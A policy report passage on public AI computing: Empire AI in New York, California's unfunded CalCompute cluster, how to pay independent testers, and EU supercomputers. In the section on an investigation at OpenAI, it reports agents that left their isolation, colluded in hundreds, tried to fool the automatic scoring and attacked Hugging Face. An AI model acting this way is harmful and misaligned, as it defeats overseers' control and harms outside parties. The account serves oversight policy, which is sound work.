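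Empire AI also limits researchers to non-confidential data. The consortium plans to add protection for medical records on part of Beta by early 2027. Safety testers may need stronger protection, because a company that lends an unreleased model will want strict security. Like NAIRR, Empire AI publishes each project's title and abstract, which makes it poorly suited to confidential government tests.

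### What researchers use it for

By November 2025, Alpha had supported 139 projects. HR&A classified 47 as biotechnology and life sciences, 40 as advanced manufacturing and clean technology, and 52 as technology and digital media. Columbia and Cornell together had 61 projects, while the two public university systems, SUNY and CUNY, had 33. More than 300 projects were waiting to use Beta when it opened, according to *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026).

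None of the three groups is for AI safety, and the published counts do not identify any project on testing frontier models, preventing deception or overseeing AI companies. Some of the 52 technology projects may include such work, but safety has clearly not been a main use. The projects Empire AI has publicised include research on malaria, decision-making in the brain, lung scans and speech therapy for children. Jeremy Blackburn, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, works on a subject closer to safety. He argues in *Empire AI is Essential Lifeline for Academic Research* that the machines help researchers fight some of the internet's worst dangers, but that is a different task from finding out whether an AI system is dangerous.

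### The safety centre

New York started to fill the gap in January 2026, when Hochul announced the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, based at Binghamton. Secunda, who studied there, led a group of donors who gave $30 million, and SUNY committed $25 million. The centre formally launched in November and, according to Hell Gate, should start work by the new year. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) describes a network of more than 80 scientists who will stay at their own institutions and use Empire AI's computing power. They will independently test the most advanced models and study how to understand, verify and align AI systems. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, one of the two interim directors, gave the example of research on stopping AI agents from escaping the closed environments where developers test them.

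If 80 scientists at the centre each had an average project, they would need 1.6 million service units a year, a quarter of the total supply. The state has not announced a reserved share for them. Unless the consortium makes a special arrangement, each scientist will have to ask their own university for time and compete with colleagues in medicine and engineering. The centre's two interim directors have influence at Empire AI. Secunda chairs the consortium's board, and Jeannette Wing of Columbia was also on it in January 2026. Their support may secure enough time, but it is a weaker guarantee than a written rule and could end when they leave.

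Access to closed models is a harder problem. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The centre's researchers will assess the frameworks, according to Hell Gate. These requirements will give them more material to study, but no right to run an unreleased model or inspect its internals. They can pay for API queries to models already on the market. SUNY's $25 million is capital funding, so the money for queries and salaries will have to come mainly from the gift and state operating support.

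### What New York gave up

A general research mandate probably made Empire AI easier to build. Columbia or Cornell would have had little reason to contribute $25 million to a machine that mostly served safety researchers, but every member could benefit from one that served medicine, climate science and engineering. The safety centre was also cheaper to start because it did not have to buy its own machines, so a state can build general capacity first and add a safety programme later.

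Safety researchers arrived after the members had divided up the computing time. Reserving 5 per cent of it for them would set aside 315,000 units a year, enough for 15 *Alignment Pretraining* runs and less than half of one member's share. The state could easily have asked for this reserve when it approved the money for Beta. Now the consortium would have to take the time from universities that have already promised it to their own researchers.

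A growth mandate also affects how officials judge success. HR&A estimated that Empire AI could raise research productivity in the state by $266 million a year, and that building it would support nearly 200 jobs a year until 2027. For the first figure, HR&A assumed that the machines would help researchers more than double their productivity, which is optimistic for teams with two or three GPUs each. Even a better estimate would not count the benefit of finding a fault in a model before it hurt someone, since most of that benefit would go to people outside New York. An official who has to show a return for the state will therefore tend to favour a drug discovery project over a safety test.

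Other states may copy the arrangement. In 2026 NSF announced a programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which Hochul's office describes as modelled on Empire AI. California's plan for a public cluster, by contrast, included safety in its purpose from the start. New York will have another chance to provide for safety work when Gamma opens, because it could reserve part of the new capacity without reducing any member's existing share.

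## CalCompute: California's public cluster, from bill to unfunded plan

CalCompute is a public computing cluster that California has written into law but not built. Legislators first approved it in 2024 as part of an AI safety bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. They approved it again in 2025 in a narrower bill, which he signed. Unlike New York, California made safety research part of the cluster's purpose from the start, but legislators weakened that wording within months. In early December 2026, CalCompute had no budget or official planning body, and a group of university researchers and campaigners was writing the plan that the state had meant to commission.

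### How the purpose changed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) on 7 February 2024. It mainly proposed safety duties for companies that train very large AI models, and a smaller part would create CalCompute, a public computing cluster. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, from the senator's office, lists two aims for the cluster, which were to conduct research into deploying large models safely and to let start-ups, researchers and community groups take part in developing them. Among the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund worried about severe risks, while Economic Security California wanted a public alternative to the few corporations that dominate the market.

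The April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gave CalCompute a "primary focus" on "research into the safe and secure deployment of large-scale artificial intelligence models" and on "fostering equitable innovation". Safety research therefore already shared the main focus with wider access. The state's Department of Technology was to hire consultants, who would create the cluster, propose a way to limit harm from its users' projects, and assess what computing capacity California could call on in an emergency. The same department would have housed the regulator, a new division to review AI developers' safety certifications.

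The final version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which legislators passed in August 2024, no longer made safety research CalCompute's primary focus and no longer included the requirements about harmful projects and emergencies. CalCompute was now to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" by fostering "research and innovation that benefits the public" and expanding access to computing. The bill now provided for a consortium that would only write a framework for a cluster, instead of consultants who would create one.

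The April version treated safety as a subject for researchers to study, while the August version lists "safe" as one of four qualities that AI developed with CalCompute's help should have. A team building a reliable tool for forecasting wildfires would fit the August wording without studying AI safety. Research on whether models deceive their users would still qualify, but it would have no priority over cancer research.

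Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because its duties depended on a model's size and cost rather than on how people used it. Legislators had already adopted the new wording by then, so the veto cannot be the reason for it, and there seems to be no published explanation. A broad purpose may have been easier to support. The University of California (UC) and the state's main union federation later backed the 2025 bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), but they backed the whole bill and may have had other reasons.

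That bill, SB 53, at first covered only CalCompute and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recorded no opposition in April 2025. Wiener added transparency rules for developers in July, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto. Its purpose clause is the one from August 2024. Wiener nevertheless told the Assembly committee in September 2025 that the cluster would "conduct research into the safe and secure deployment" of large models, nearly the wording legislators had dropped. Whoever allocates computing time would have to follow the statute, which doesn't require such research.

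### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) placed a consortium of 14 unpaid members inside the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which oversees much of the state's administration and technology. The Secretary of Government Operations, who serves in the governor's cabinet, appoints eight of them. Four come from UC, other research institutions and national laboratories, and four are experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three people such as ethicists and consumer advocates.

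No seat is reserved for AI safety, although a safety researcher could fill one of the expert seats. The vetoed bill would have included a safety expert on a separate board overseeing frontier models, but SB 53 has no such board.

The consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to place CalCompute within UC. The cluster must include a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform, staff to run it, and staff to train and support users, so rented capacity or donated credits, which the NAIRR pilot relied on, would not be enough. However, UC may accept private donations for CalCompute, and the law sets no conditions on them, so an AI company could still pay for part of the cluster.

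The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027 and must cover seven elements:

1. the public, private and non-profit cloud infrastructure that California already has
2. the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, with possible sources of money
3. how to govern and operate it
4. the rules of use, including how to choose users and projects
5. the state's technology workforce and fair ways to strengthen it
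6. any proposed partnerships or contracts with companies and other outside bodies, with evidence that they respect the ownership rule and the preference for UC
7. how to give priority to existing public employees

The fourth element matters most for safety research. Legislators left the rules of use open, so the consortium could recommend reserving a tenth of the cluster for safety work, or none of it.

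The consortium dissolves once it delivers the report, and the Legislature has no obligation to build what the report recommends. The section of the law takes effect only when the Legislature appropriates money for it, so until then no one has a legal duty to appoint members or meet the deadline.

### Left out of the budget

GovOps expected the consortium and its report to cost $2.5 million, mostly for contractors, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). That would have been about $7 of every million dollars in the state's final 2026–27 budget, which the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) lists as including $351.7 billion of spending.

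CalCompute nevertheless dropped out of the budget in the May 2026 revision, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The state's finances were fairly good at the time. The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, noted that the three-year revenue forecast had risen by $16.8 billion, although California was also losing billions in federal funding. There seems to be no public explanation for the omission. Officials may have been wary of the much larger spending that would follow the report, since the cost of the report itself can hardly have been the obstacle.

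The funding condition had helped CalCompute through the Legislature. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, argued correctly that the cluster would add no state costs because it depended on an appropriation. This probably removed a reason to vote against the bill. The condition also allowed the state to drop the project later without breaking the law or announcing a decision.

### A consortium without the state

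In spring 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition explained in *What the Consortium Does* that nobody could form the consortium until the Legislature provided money. The coalition includes UC students, alumni, faculty and several advocacy groups, and its founding campuses are Berkeley and Riverside. It was then collecting nominations to pass on to the officials who would make the appointments.

After the budget left out CalCompute, the group formed a consortium itself. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that it had the necessary contacts and that "GovOps gave us their blessing". Members include researchers from seven California universities, among them Stanford and the University of Southern California, as well as outside organisations such as New York's Empire AI.

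GovOps can approve of the group, but only an appropriation can bring the statute into force. The group therefore can't demand information from state agencies, and its report won't be the one SB 53 requires, even if it covers all seven elements. GovOps can still pass the report to legislators, who can use it as they would any outside study. The official consortium would also have only given advice, so the group lacks less authority than it might seem.

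The change in membership probably matters more. Under SB 53, officials in both houses of the Legislature would have chosen some of the members, and unions would have had three seats. The new group chooses its own members, and no unions appear in StateScoop's account. The UC CalCompute Coalition's *What Is CalCompute?* lists Encode and the Economic Security Project among the coalition's partners, both of which also supported the earlier bill. People who have campaigned for a public cluster are unlikely to conclude that California should rent its computing or spend the money on something else, so somebody with no stake in the answer will need to check their cost figures.

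Members of the official consortium would also have answered to the people who appointed them, and California's open-meetings law would probably have applied to them. The private group has promised progress reports and quarterly updates, but nobody outside it can enforce those promises.

It also appears to have little money. In a funding appeal under the name CalCompute, the group described itself as a non-profit and "not a government agency". It asked for about $13,700, with $3,700 for language models to help with research and writing and $10,000 for computing time. That is about 0.5 per cent of what GovOps had expected the work to cost. The group may have other income, and volunteers can map existing clusters and interview their users. But a reliable price for a data centre depends on quotes for power, cooling and construction, which usually require paid specialists.

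The report had not appeared by early December 2026. In August, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in its register of required reports, showed the January deadline and no filing. The group had scheduled the cost analysis for September, governance and rules of use for October, and the remaining elements for December. On 1 December StateScoop still expected the report by the deadline. Romo said it would show who in California has computing capacity, who needs it and how they could share it. That would cover the first element well, but it is unclear how much the report will settle about cost, governance and the choice of projects.

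### The arguments over purpose and ownership

Supporters first argue that universities have far less computing power than large AI companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a newspaper report that Stanford's language-processing group had 68 GPUs for all its work, while Meta planned to acquire 350,000. The Assembly's privacy committee added that universities normally study whether new technologies are safe and effective, but cannot do so for AI without more computing power.

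The comparison with Meta exaggerates the problem for safety research. Sixty-eight GPUs can supply almost 600,000 GPU-hours a year, which, if they are H100s, is enough for about 30 of the *Alignment Pretraining* runs. No state could match Meta, and much safety research doesn't require that much computing power. The stronger argument for a public cluster is that even a small share of one would be a large improvement for the typical academic, who has four GPUs.

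The UC CalCompute Coalition wants CalCompute to do much more than support research. It has advertised the cluster as a cloud platform where state agencies could store records and run AI tools without their data leaving California. It has also published opinion pieces arguing that CalCompute could connect the separate agencies that deal with veterans in Los Angeles's courts, and that the war with Iran showed that commercial data centres can become military targets.

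These are arguments for a government cloud, which must protect personal records and run without interruption. A safety researcher may instead need several hundred GPUs for a week and permission to run models that misbehave. One organisation could provide both services, but the two would compete for the same money. Agencies that relied on the platform every day would also have a strong claim to its capacity.

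Romo told StateScoop that AI safety oversight was very important but "such a small aspect" of what the group had in mind. GovOps, by contrast, recommended CalCompute in November 2026 as a machine for independent safety testing, which is close to the purpose that legislators removed in 2024. A future appropriation could reserve computing time for safety work. Without a reserve, the broad wording of SB 53 would allow almost any balance between safety work and other uses.

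The coalition argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two-thirds of the world's cloud market and can favour the AI companies they invest in. A public cluster would free its users from depending on those companies, but only for work on open-weight models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to let outside researchers run or inspect their models.

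California can also get AI services without owning a cluster. In June 2026 Newsom announced that state agencies could use Anthropic's Claude at half price, according to StateScoop. The discount weakens the case for building a platform to run agencies' everyday AI tools, although it makes the state more dependent on a company it regulates. Some colleges are also setting up their own data centres. *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reports that UC and the community colleges are discussing whether to expand such alternatives while they continue to buy from companies. A new central cluster could duplicate this work, but the preference for UC would also allow the state to build on it by enlarging a machine at an existing campus centre.

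Few organisations have argued against CalCompute itself. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another industry group asked for changes to SB 53, but the objections the Assembly's privacy committee quoted concern trade secrets, whistleblower rules, penalties and which developers the bill covered. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) called the original two-part bill far less controversial than SB 1047. The clearest official warning came from the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, which described UC's possible cost of operating the cluster as "unknown but potentially significant".

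### What a useful cluster would cost

Neither GovOps nor the coalition seems to have published a price, but other public machines allow a rough estimate. A reasonable minimum is a cluster equivalent to 1,000 H100s. That is about 30 per cent more capacity than Empire AI's two machines, which cannot meet demand from ten member institutions. UC alone has ten campuses. At 80 per cent use, the cluster would supply 7 million GPU-hours a year.

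Isambard-AI cost about $300 million for 5,448 GPUs, or $55,000 each. The Beta system of New York's Empire AI consortium cost $40 million for 288 newer chips, or $139,000 each. The consortium counts each chip as two H100s, which brings the price to about $69,000 per H100. A price of $60,000 per GPU lies between the two. Isambard-AI's chips and cooling draw about 1.1 kilowatts per GPU, so 1.3 kilowatts leaves room for storage and networking. The table's electricity price, staff numbers, staff costs and repair rate are assumptions.

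| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 1,000 GPUs × $60,000 | $60 million, once |
| Electricity | 1,300 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.20 | $2.3 million a year |
| Staff | 20 people × $200,000 | $4 million a year |
| Repairs and support contracts | 5 per cent of the purchase price | $3 million a year |
| Five-year total | $60 million + 5 × $9.3 million | About $106 million |

This comes to about $21 million a year, or $3 per GPU-hour used. The purchase price matters most. Buying at Empire AI's price would add about 10 per cent to the yearly total, while electricity that cost 50 per cent more would add only about 5 per cent. The estimate also assumes that UC has a suitable building with enough power. A new building could add tens of millions of dollars and years of delay, as New York has found.

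A machine as large as Isambard-AI would cost about $300 million to buy. With twice the staff and the other assumptions unchanged, it would cost another $35 million a year to run. Each GPU-hour used would cost about $2.50, because staff costs would be spread over more chips.

Renting 1,000 H100s all year at $2.50 an hour would cost $21.9 million, almost the same as owning the smaller cluster. The state would also need some staff to help users of a rented cluster, so renting would probably cost a little more. Khandelwal and colleagues found a much larger advantage for owning, but they left out electricity and staff.

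Price alone is therefore a weak reason for California to own a cluster of this size, and control over the rules and the data is a better one. The private consortium plans to study when owning becomes cheaper than renting, but SB 53 already requires an owned platform. If the consortium finds that renting is better, legislators would have to change the law to act on that finding.

Even the smaller cluster would be useful for safety research if some of its time were reserved for that purpose. A tenth of it, or 100 GPUs, would provide 700,000 GPU-hours a year at a cost of about $2.1 million, enough for 35 runs like those in *Alignment Pretraining*. Those GPUs could instead keep one copy of Kimi K3 running all year, which requires at least 70 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

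The purchase alone would cost 24 times as much as the planning work the state did not fund. The Legislature's next regular chance to provide money is the 2027–28 budget, which a new governor will propose in January 2027, just after the private group's report is due. If that budget included money for a machine, CalCompute could open in an existing university building in 2028, based on the nine months New York needed for Alpha. If it took as long as Isambard-AI, it could open in 2029.

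## Who pays when outsiders test or investigate an AI company

In November 2026, GovOps proposed using California's unfunded CalCompute cluster to give outside testers computing power that AI companies don't control. An investigation at OpenAI that summer had shown why testers might need it. Three researchers used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's own services to study how the company's agents had come to attack another company.

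### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

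OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they were looking for ways to fool the automatic scoring. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in to help the group. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

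The main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. If they averaged five million tokens, one person would need about 160 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts and summarise what they found. This used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The total was ten times what the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent. METR takes no payment from companies for such assessments, but it accepts free credits.

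GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis was unreliable, and it ran to well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. One copy of the model missed a large amount of data when preparing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them, though they noticed no lies.

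Greenblatt called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by TIME. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge criticised the use of "unproven and currently flawed tools" to make up for too little human time. But METR argued that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the same time without AI, which seems right given the amount of text.

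### Money, tools and records

The investigators depended on OpenAI for the credits, the model that read the records, and permission to see those records. Public compute could replace the credits and partly replace the model, but it could not give them permission to see the records.

At $2.50 an hour, $400,000 would rent 160,000 GPU-hours. This is only a rough guide to what a public machine would need, because OpenAI sets its own API prices and another model could take more or fewer hours to do the same reading. A CalCompute cluster of 1,000 GPUs could supply that with about 2 per cent of its annual output. But doing the work in six days would take more than 1,100 GPUs running continuously, over twice as many as Empire AI has. A public machine's operators would have to suspend most other projects, or the investigators would have to work more slowly.

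Nothing suggests that the free credits changed METR's findings, but a less cooperative company could refuse or withdraw such credits. Public compute would remove that risk for the analysis.

Public computing power would also let investigators use an open-weight model that had no part in the incident. They could ask it about hacking without anyone's permission, whereas OpenAI's filters obstructed the team's work until OpenAI switched them off. Investigators could instead have used a competitor's closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, but OpenAI would probably have objected to sending confidential transcripts to a competitor.

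However, open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, at least on cyber tasks, and a less capable model would probably make even more mistakes than GPT-5.6 Sol. It may be better to have the company's model read the transcripts first and then check a sample with an unrelated open-weight model. Checking a tenth of the transcripts would cost about $40,000 at the same rate. People would then have to resolve disagreements between the models, and three investigators working for six days have only 18 working days between them. The check would also miss any error that both models made.

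Access to records affected the investigation most. OpenAI limited the period under study to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards during training and their later intrusion into more of OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also did not cover whether the company's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. For the third, it provided nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

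The extra records substantially changed the investigators' understanding. For example, they had thought one recurring name referred to a phase of the agents' project, and learned only on the last visit that it was an agent's name. More computing power would not have corrected that mistake while they had only the smaller set of records. They also could not question the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and said it had barred even its own researchers from using it.

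OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI states in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that METR's work informed its own analysis and that it also engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

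The investigators disclosed that they worried their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced their judgement during drafting and in discussions over redactions. They stand by their conclusions and describe OpenAI as very forthcoming. Their worry was about losing access, so government funding for all the computing would not have eased it.

Outside investigators will depend on an AI company's cooperation unless they have a legal power to obtain its records. A proposed California ballot measure would create a commission that could conduct investigations and audits, issue emergency orders and certify independent evaluators, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*.

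### Certified testers and a public machine

California has started to regulate the outsiders who test AI systems. State senator Jerry McNerney's Senate Bill 813 gives GovOps until the start of 2028 to certify independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check AI companies' systems for safety risks. Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued that month, describes the verification organisations as having enough technical expertise to review models objectively and recommend ways to reduce the risks they find. A companion law by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Webster (2026) reported on the two legislators' joint effort in June, in *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*.

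Certification can keep out incompetent testers, but it doesn't settle who chooses and pays the competent ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that claims about AI safety still rest on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. An assessor who depends on fees from a few developers has a reason not to become known as the strictest. The federation therefore proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators.

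Skilled people are also scarce. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's 2025 AI law, concludes that the state must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One member of the report's writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Cheaper computing would not stop companies from hiring the people certified testers need.

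GovOps published its own recommendations on 18 November 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main ones. The state would set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. GovOps also recommended CalCompute as a publicly owned resource for testing, though this is not among the main proposals. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to verification organisations would reportedly fund it.

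This would make testers less dependent on the company for equipment, because the developer would pay the state and a tester could use CalCompute whether or not the developer liked its findings. CalCompute would have an income that did not depend on the annual budget, which did not include it in 2026. Testers would also have a stronger claim to use CalCompute than they have under the broad purpose clause in SB 53, because fees for their work would help fund it.

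The developer would still pay the tester's own fee and might still choose the tester. Closed models would stay on their developers' machines unless the developers gave the state a copy of the parameters, which they would resist for fear of theft. CalCompute could run open-weight models, provide the environments in which agents carry out test tasks, and analyse records. Even the records would require strong security, so a university machine like Empire AI, which accepts only non-confidential data, would not be enough.

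### What a surcharge might raise

The revenue from a surcharge on verification fees would depend on how much developers pay for verification. Suppose eight developers each pay $3 million a year, half of it for five testers at $300,000 each and half for queries to models, overheads and other costs. Total fees would be $24 million, and a 10 per cent surcharge would raise $2.4 million. These figures are assumptions, since the certified market does not exist yet.

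The same $2.4 million would cover the credits for six investigations like METR's or rent 960,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 each, enough to run about 110 GPUs all year or 1,000 GPUs for 40 days. A 1,000-GPU CalCompute would cost roughly $21 million a year, with the purchase price spread over five years. The table compares this case with two larger markets.

| Fees per year | Yield at 10 per cent | Investigations at $400,000 each | Share of the cluster's yearly cost | Rate needed to pay for the whole cluster |
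|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 million | $2.4 million | 6 | 11 per cent | 88 per cent |
| $100 million | $10 million | 25 | 48 per cent | 21 per cent |
| $200 million | $20 million | 50 | 95 per cent | 11 per cent |

In the largest market, each of the eight developers would pay $25 million a year. Payments could conceivably reach that level if testers follow every stage of a model's development and run very long agent evaluations, but they will probably be much lower in the first years.

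A modest surcharge could therefore pay for investigations even if it raised far too little for a cluster. METR had documented dozens of incidents in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to examine the most serious ones. Most of these would involve fewer than 1,200 agents and so cost less than $400,000 each to investigate, and $2.4 million a year might be enough.

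Investigations also need a lot of computing for a few days and then very little, so rented machines suit them better than owned ones. SB 53 rules out renting for CalCompute itself, but the Legislature could let surcharge money pay for rented capacity until the cluster opened. Alternatively, it could pay for the cluster from general funds and use the surcharge for the testers' share of the running costs, which would be easier to sustain. At $3 per GPU-hour, $2.4 million would cover 800,000 hours, about 11 per cent of the cluster's annual output.

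The surcharge money would also arrive too late to buy the cluster. GovOps has until January 2028 to certify the first organisations, so the surcharge would raise little before then, but the cluster's $60 million purchase price would be due at the start. That price equals 25 years of surcharge revenue in the smallest market. The state would have to advance the money or borrow against uncertain future fees.

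The surcharge would also make testing more expensive. A developer that commissioned the minimum would pay less towards CalCompute than one that invited close scrutiny. This would matter little if the state required a fixed programme of tests, but if developers could choose how much testing to buy, it would discourage the more careful ones. Developers could also reduce the charge by giving testers free credits instead of fees. For METR's investigation, OpenAI provided credits but paid no fee, so a surcharge would have raised nothing. If the law had counted the credits as a fee, a 10 per cent surcharge would have raised $40,000.

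### The bills of December 2026

On 7 December, legislators introduced several bills that take up the November recommendations. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes one of them, Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), which would place evaluators inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The state would assign the evaluators so that companies could not choose the most lenient ones. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, and the state's emergency office could order a company to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

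AB 1 would therefore make testers less dependent on permission, which matters more than the cost of computing. An evaluator already working at OpenAI would not have had to wait for an invitation in July. Bauer-Kahan's summary does not mention computing power for the evaluators or a fee to pay for it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the bill also has a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. Such a centre could be a suitable place for a testing machine if legislators chose to fund one.

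Senate Bill 27 (SB 27), by state senator Josh Becker, concerns developers' own computing. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that it would limit the resources developers can use, and Mowshowitz adds that they would have to spend a minimum on safety and security. Neither account mentions supplying computing power to outside testers. However, if credits given to those testers counted toward the minimum, a developer could meet part of its obligation by paying for outside scrutiny.

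Federal law could reduce the surcharge's income. The draft AI framework by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If that ended mandatory testing in California, developers would pay fewer fees to verification organisations, and the surcharge would raise less just as the state was trying to pay for its machine.

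### Charging developers directly

California could charge large developers an annual levy instead. Eight developers paying about $2.6 million each would cover the cluster's yearly cost of $21 million. The levy would add 2.6 per cent to the costs of a company that spent $100 million on frontier research, but less than 0.03 per cent for one that spent $10 billion. A levy in proportion to research spending would be fairer. If the eight companies spent $40 billion between them, a rate of about 0.05 per cent would be enough.

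A levy has clear advantages over the surcharge because its revenue would not depend on how many tests a company bought or whether it paid in credits. The state could plan a purchase around that revenue, and a company could not lower its bill by avoiding scrutiny. The California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, a version of the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, proposed something similar. It would have let a state division for frontier models charge fees and keep them in a dedicated fund.

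A levy would be more visible, and companies would have more reason to fight it. California generally treats a charge as a tax if it raises more than the cost of regulating the companies that pay it, and a tax needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of the Legislature. A machine used only for testing would be easier to defend as a cost of regulation than one that also served cancer researchers. The same problem could affect the surcharge. The state would also depend on the industry's money, but the rate would be fixed in law, so no single company could cut it after an unwelcome finding.

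Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that governments should require testing of the most advanced models before release and invest in secure infrastructure for that testing. If general taxes funded the infrastructure, the public would pay much of the cost of checking private products. A levy would shift more of that cost to the companies whose models need testing.

### Requiring developers to supply computing

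The state could also require each developer to give authorised testers a set amount of computing power, which would make arrangements like OpenAI's voluntary one with METR mandatory. This would be cheap for the companies, since $400,000 is 0.4 per cent of the research spending that would bring a developer under AB 1's strictest rules. The state would not have to buy chips that might soon be outdated.

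Developers have to supply most of the computing for tests of a closed model anyway, but a legal duty to do so would stop them from using it as a bargaining tool. The law would have to cover processing speed as well as dollar value. OpenAI first allowed the METR team to process 40 million tokens a minute and eventually raised the limit to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, one pass over all of them would have taken nearly three hours at the first limit and about 16 minutes at the last. Since investigators needed many passes, a company could obey a law that covered only dollar value and still delay them for weeks. The law would also have to specify which version of a model testers could use and when the company must switch off filters that block legitimate tests.

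The duty would be a poor substitute for public compute when investigators analyse a company's records, because they would still rely on the company's own model to judge the conduct of its agents. The state could divide the costs by having developers supply queries to the models under test and using a levy to pay for separate machines to read the records and score the results. Under the assumptions above, even the smallest surcharge could pay for a useful amount of this analysis.

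Testers would still have to send their questions through the developer's systems. A company that kept the questions could train its next model to pass the same tests without making it safer in real use. The law could prohibit this and require the company to delete them, but the state would then need to inspect the company's records to check that it had complied.

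## The European Union: shared supercomputers and a regulator with testing powers

The European Union already has a right to examine AI companies' work, as California's state evaluators would under AB 1. Since August 2026 its AI Office, a part of the European Commission, has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models, including their parameters. The Union also helps pay for some of the world's largest public computers, but there seems to be no published arrangement that gives the AI Office time on them.

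### EuroHPC and the AI Factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) buys supercomputers with money from the EU and participating countries. By July 2026 it had deployed 12 machines, including JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque in France, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). JUPITER has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI.

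The Union can pay up to half the purchase price of an AI supercomputer and up to half its running costs, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council validates position on use of supercomputers for development of AI*. The host country and its partners pay the rest. The Union distributes a share of the computing time proportional to its contribution, and the countries that helped pay for the machine keep the remainder for their own users.

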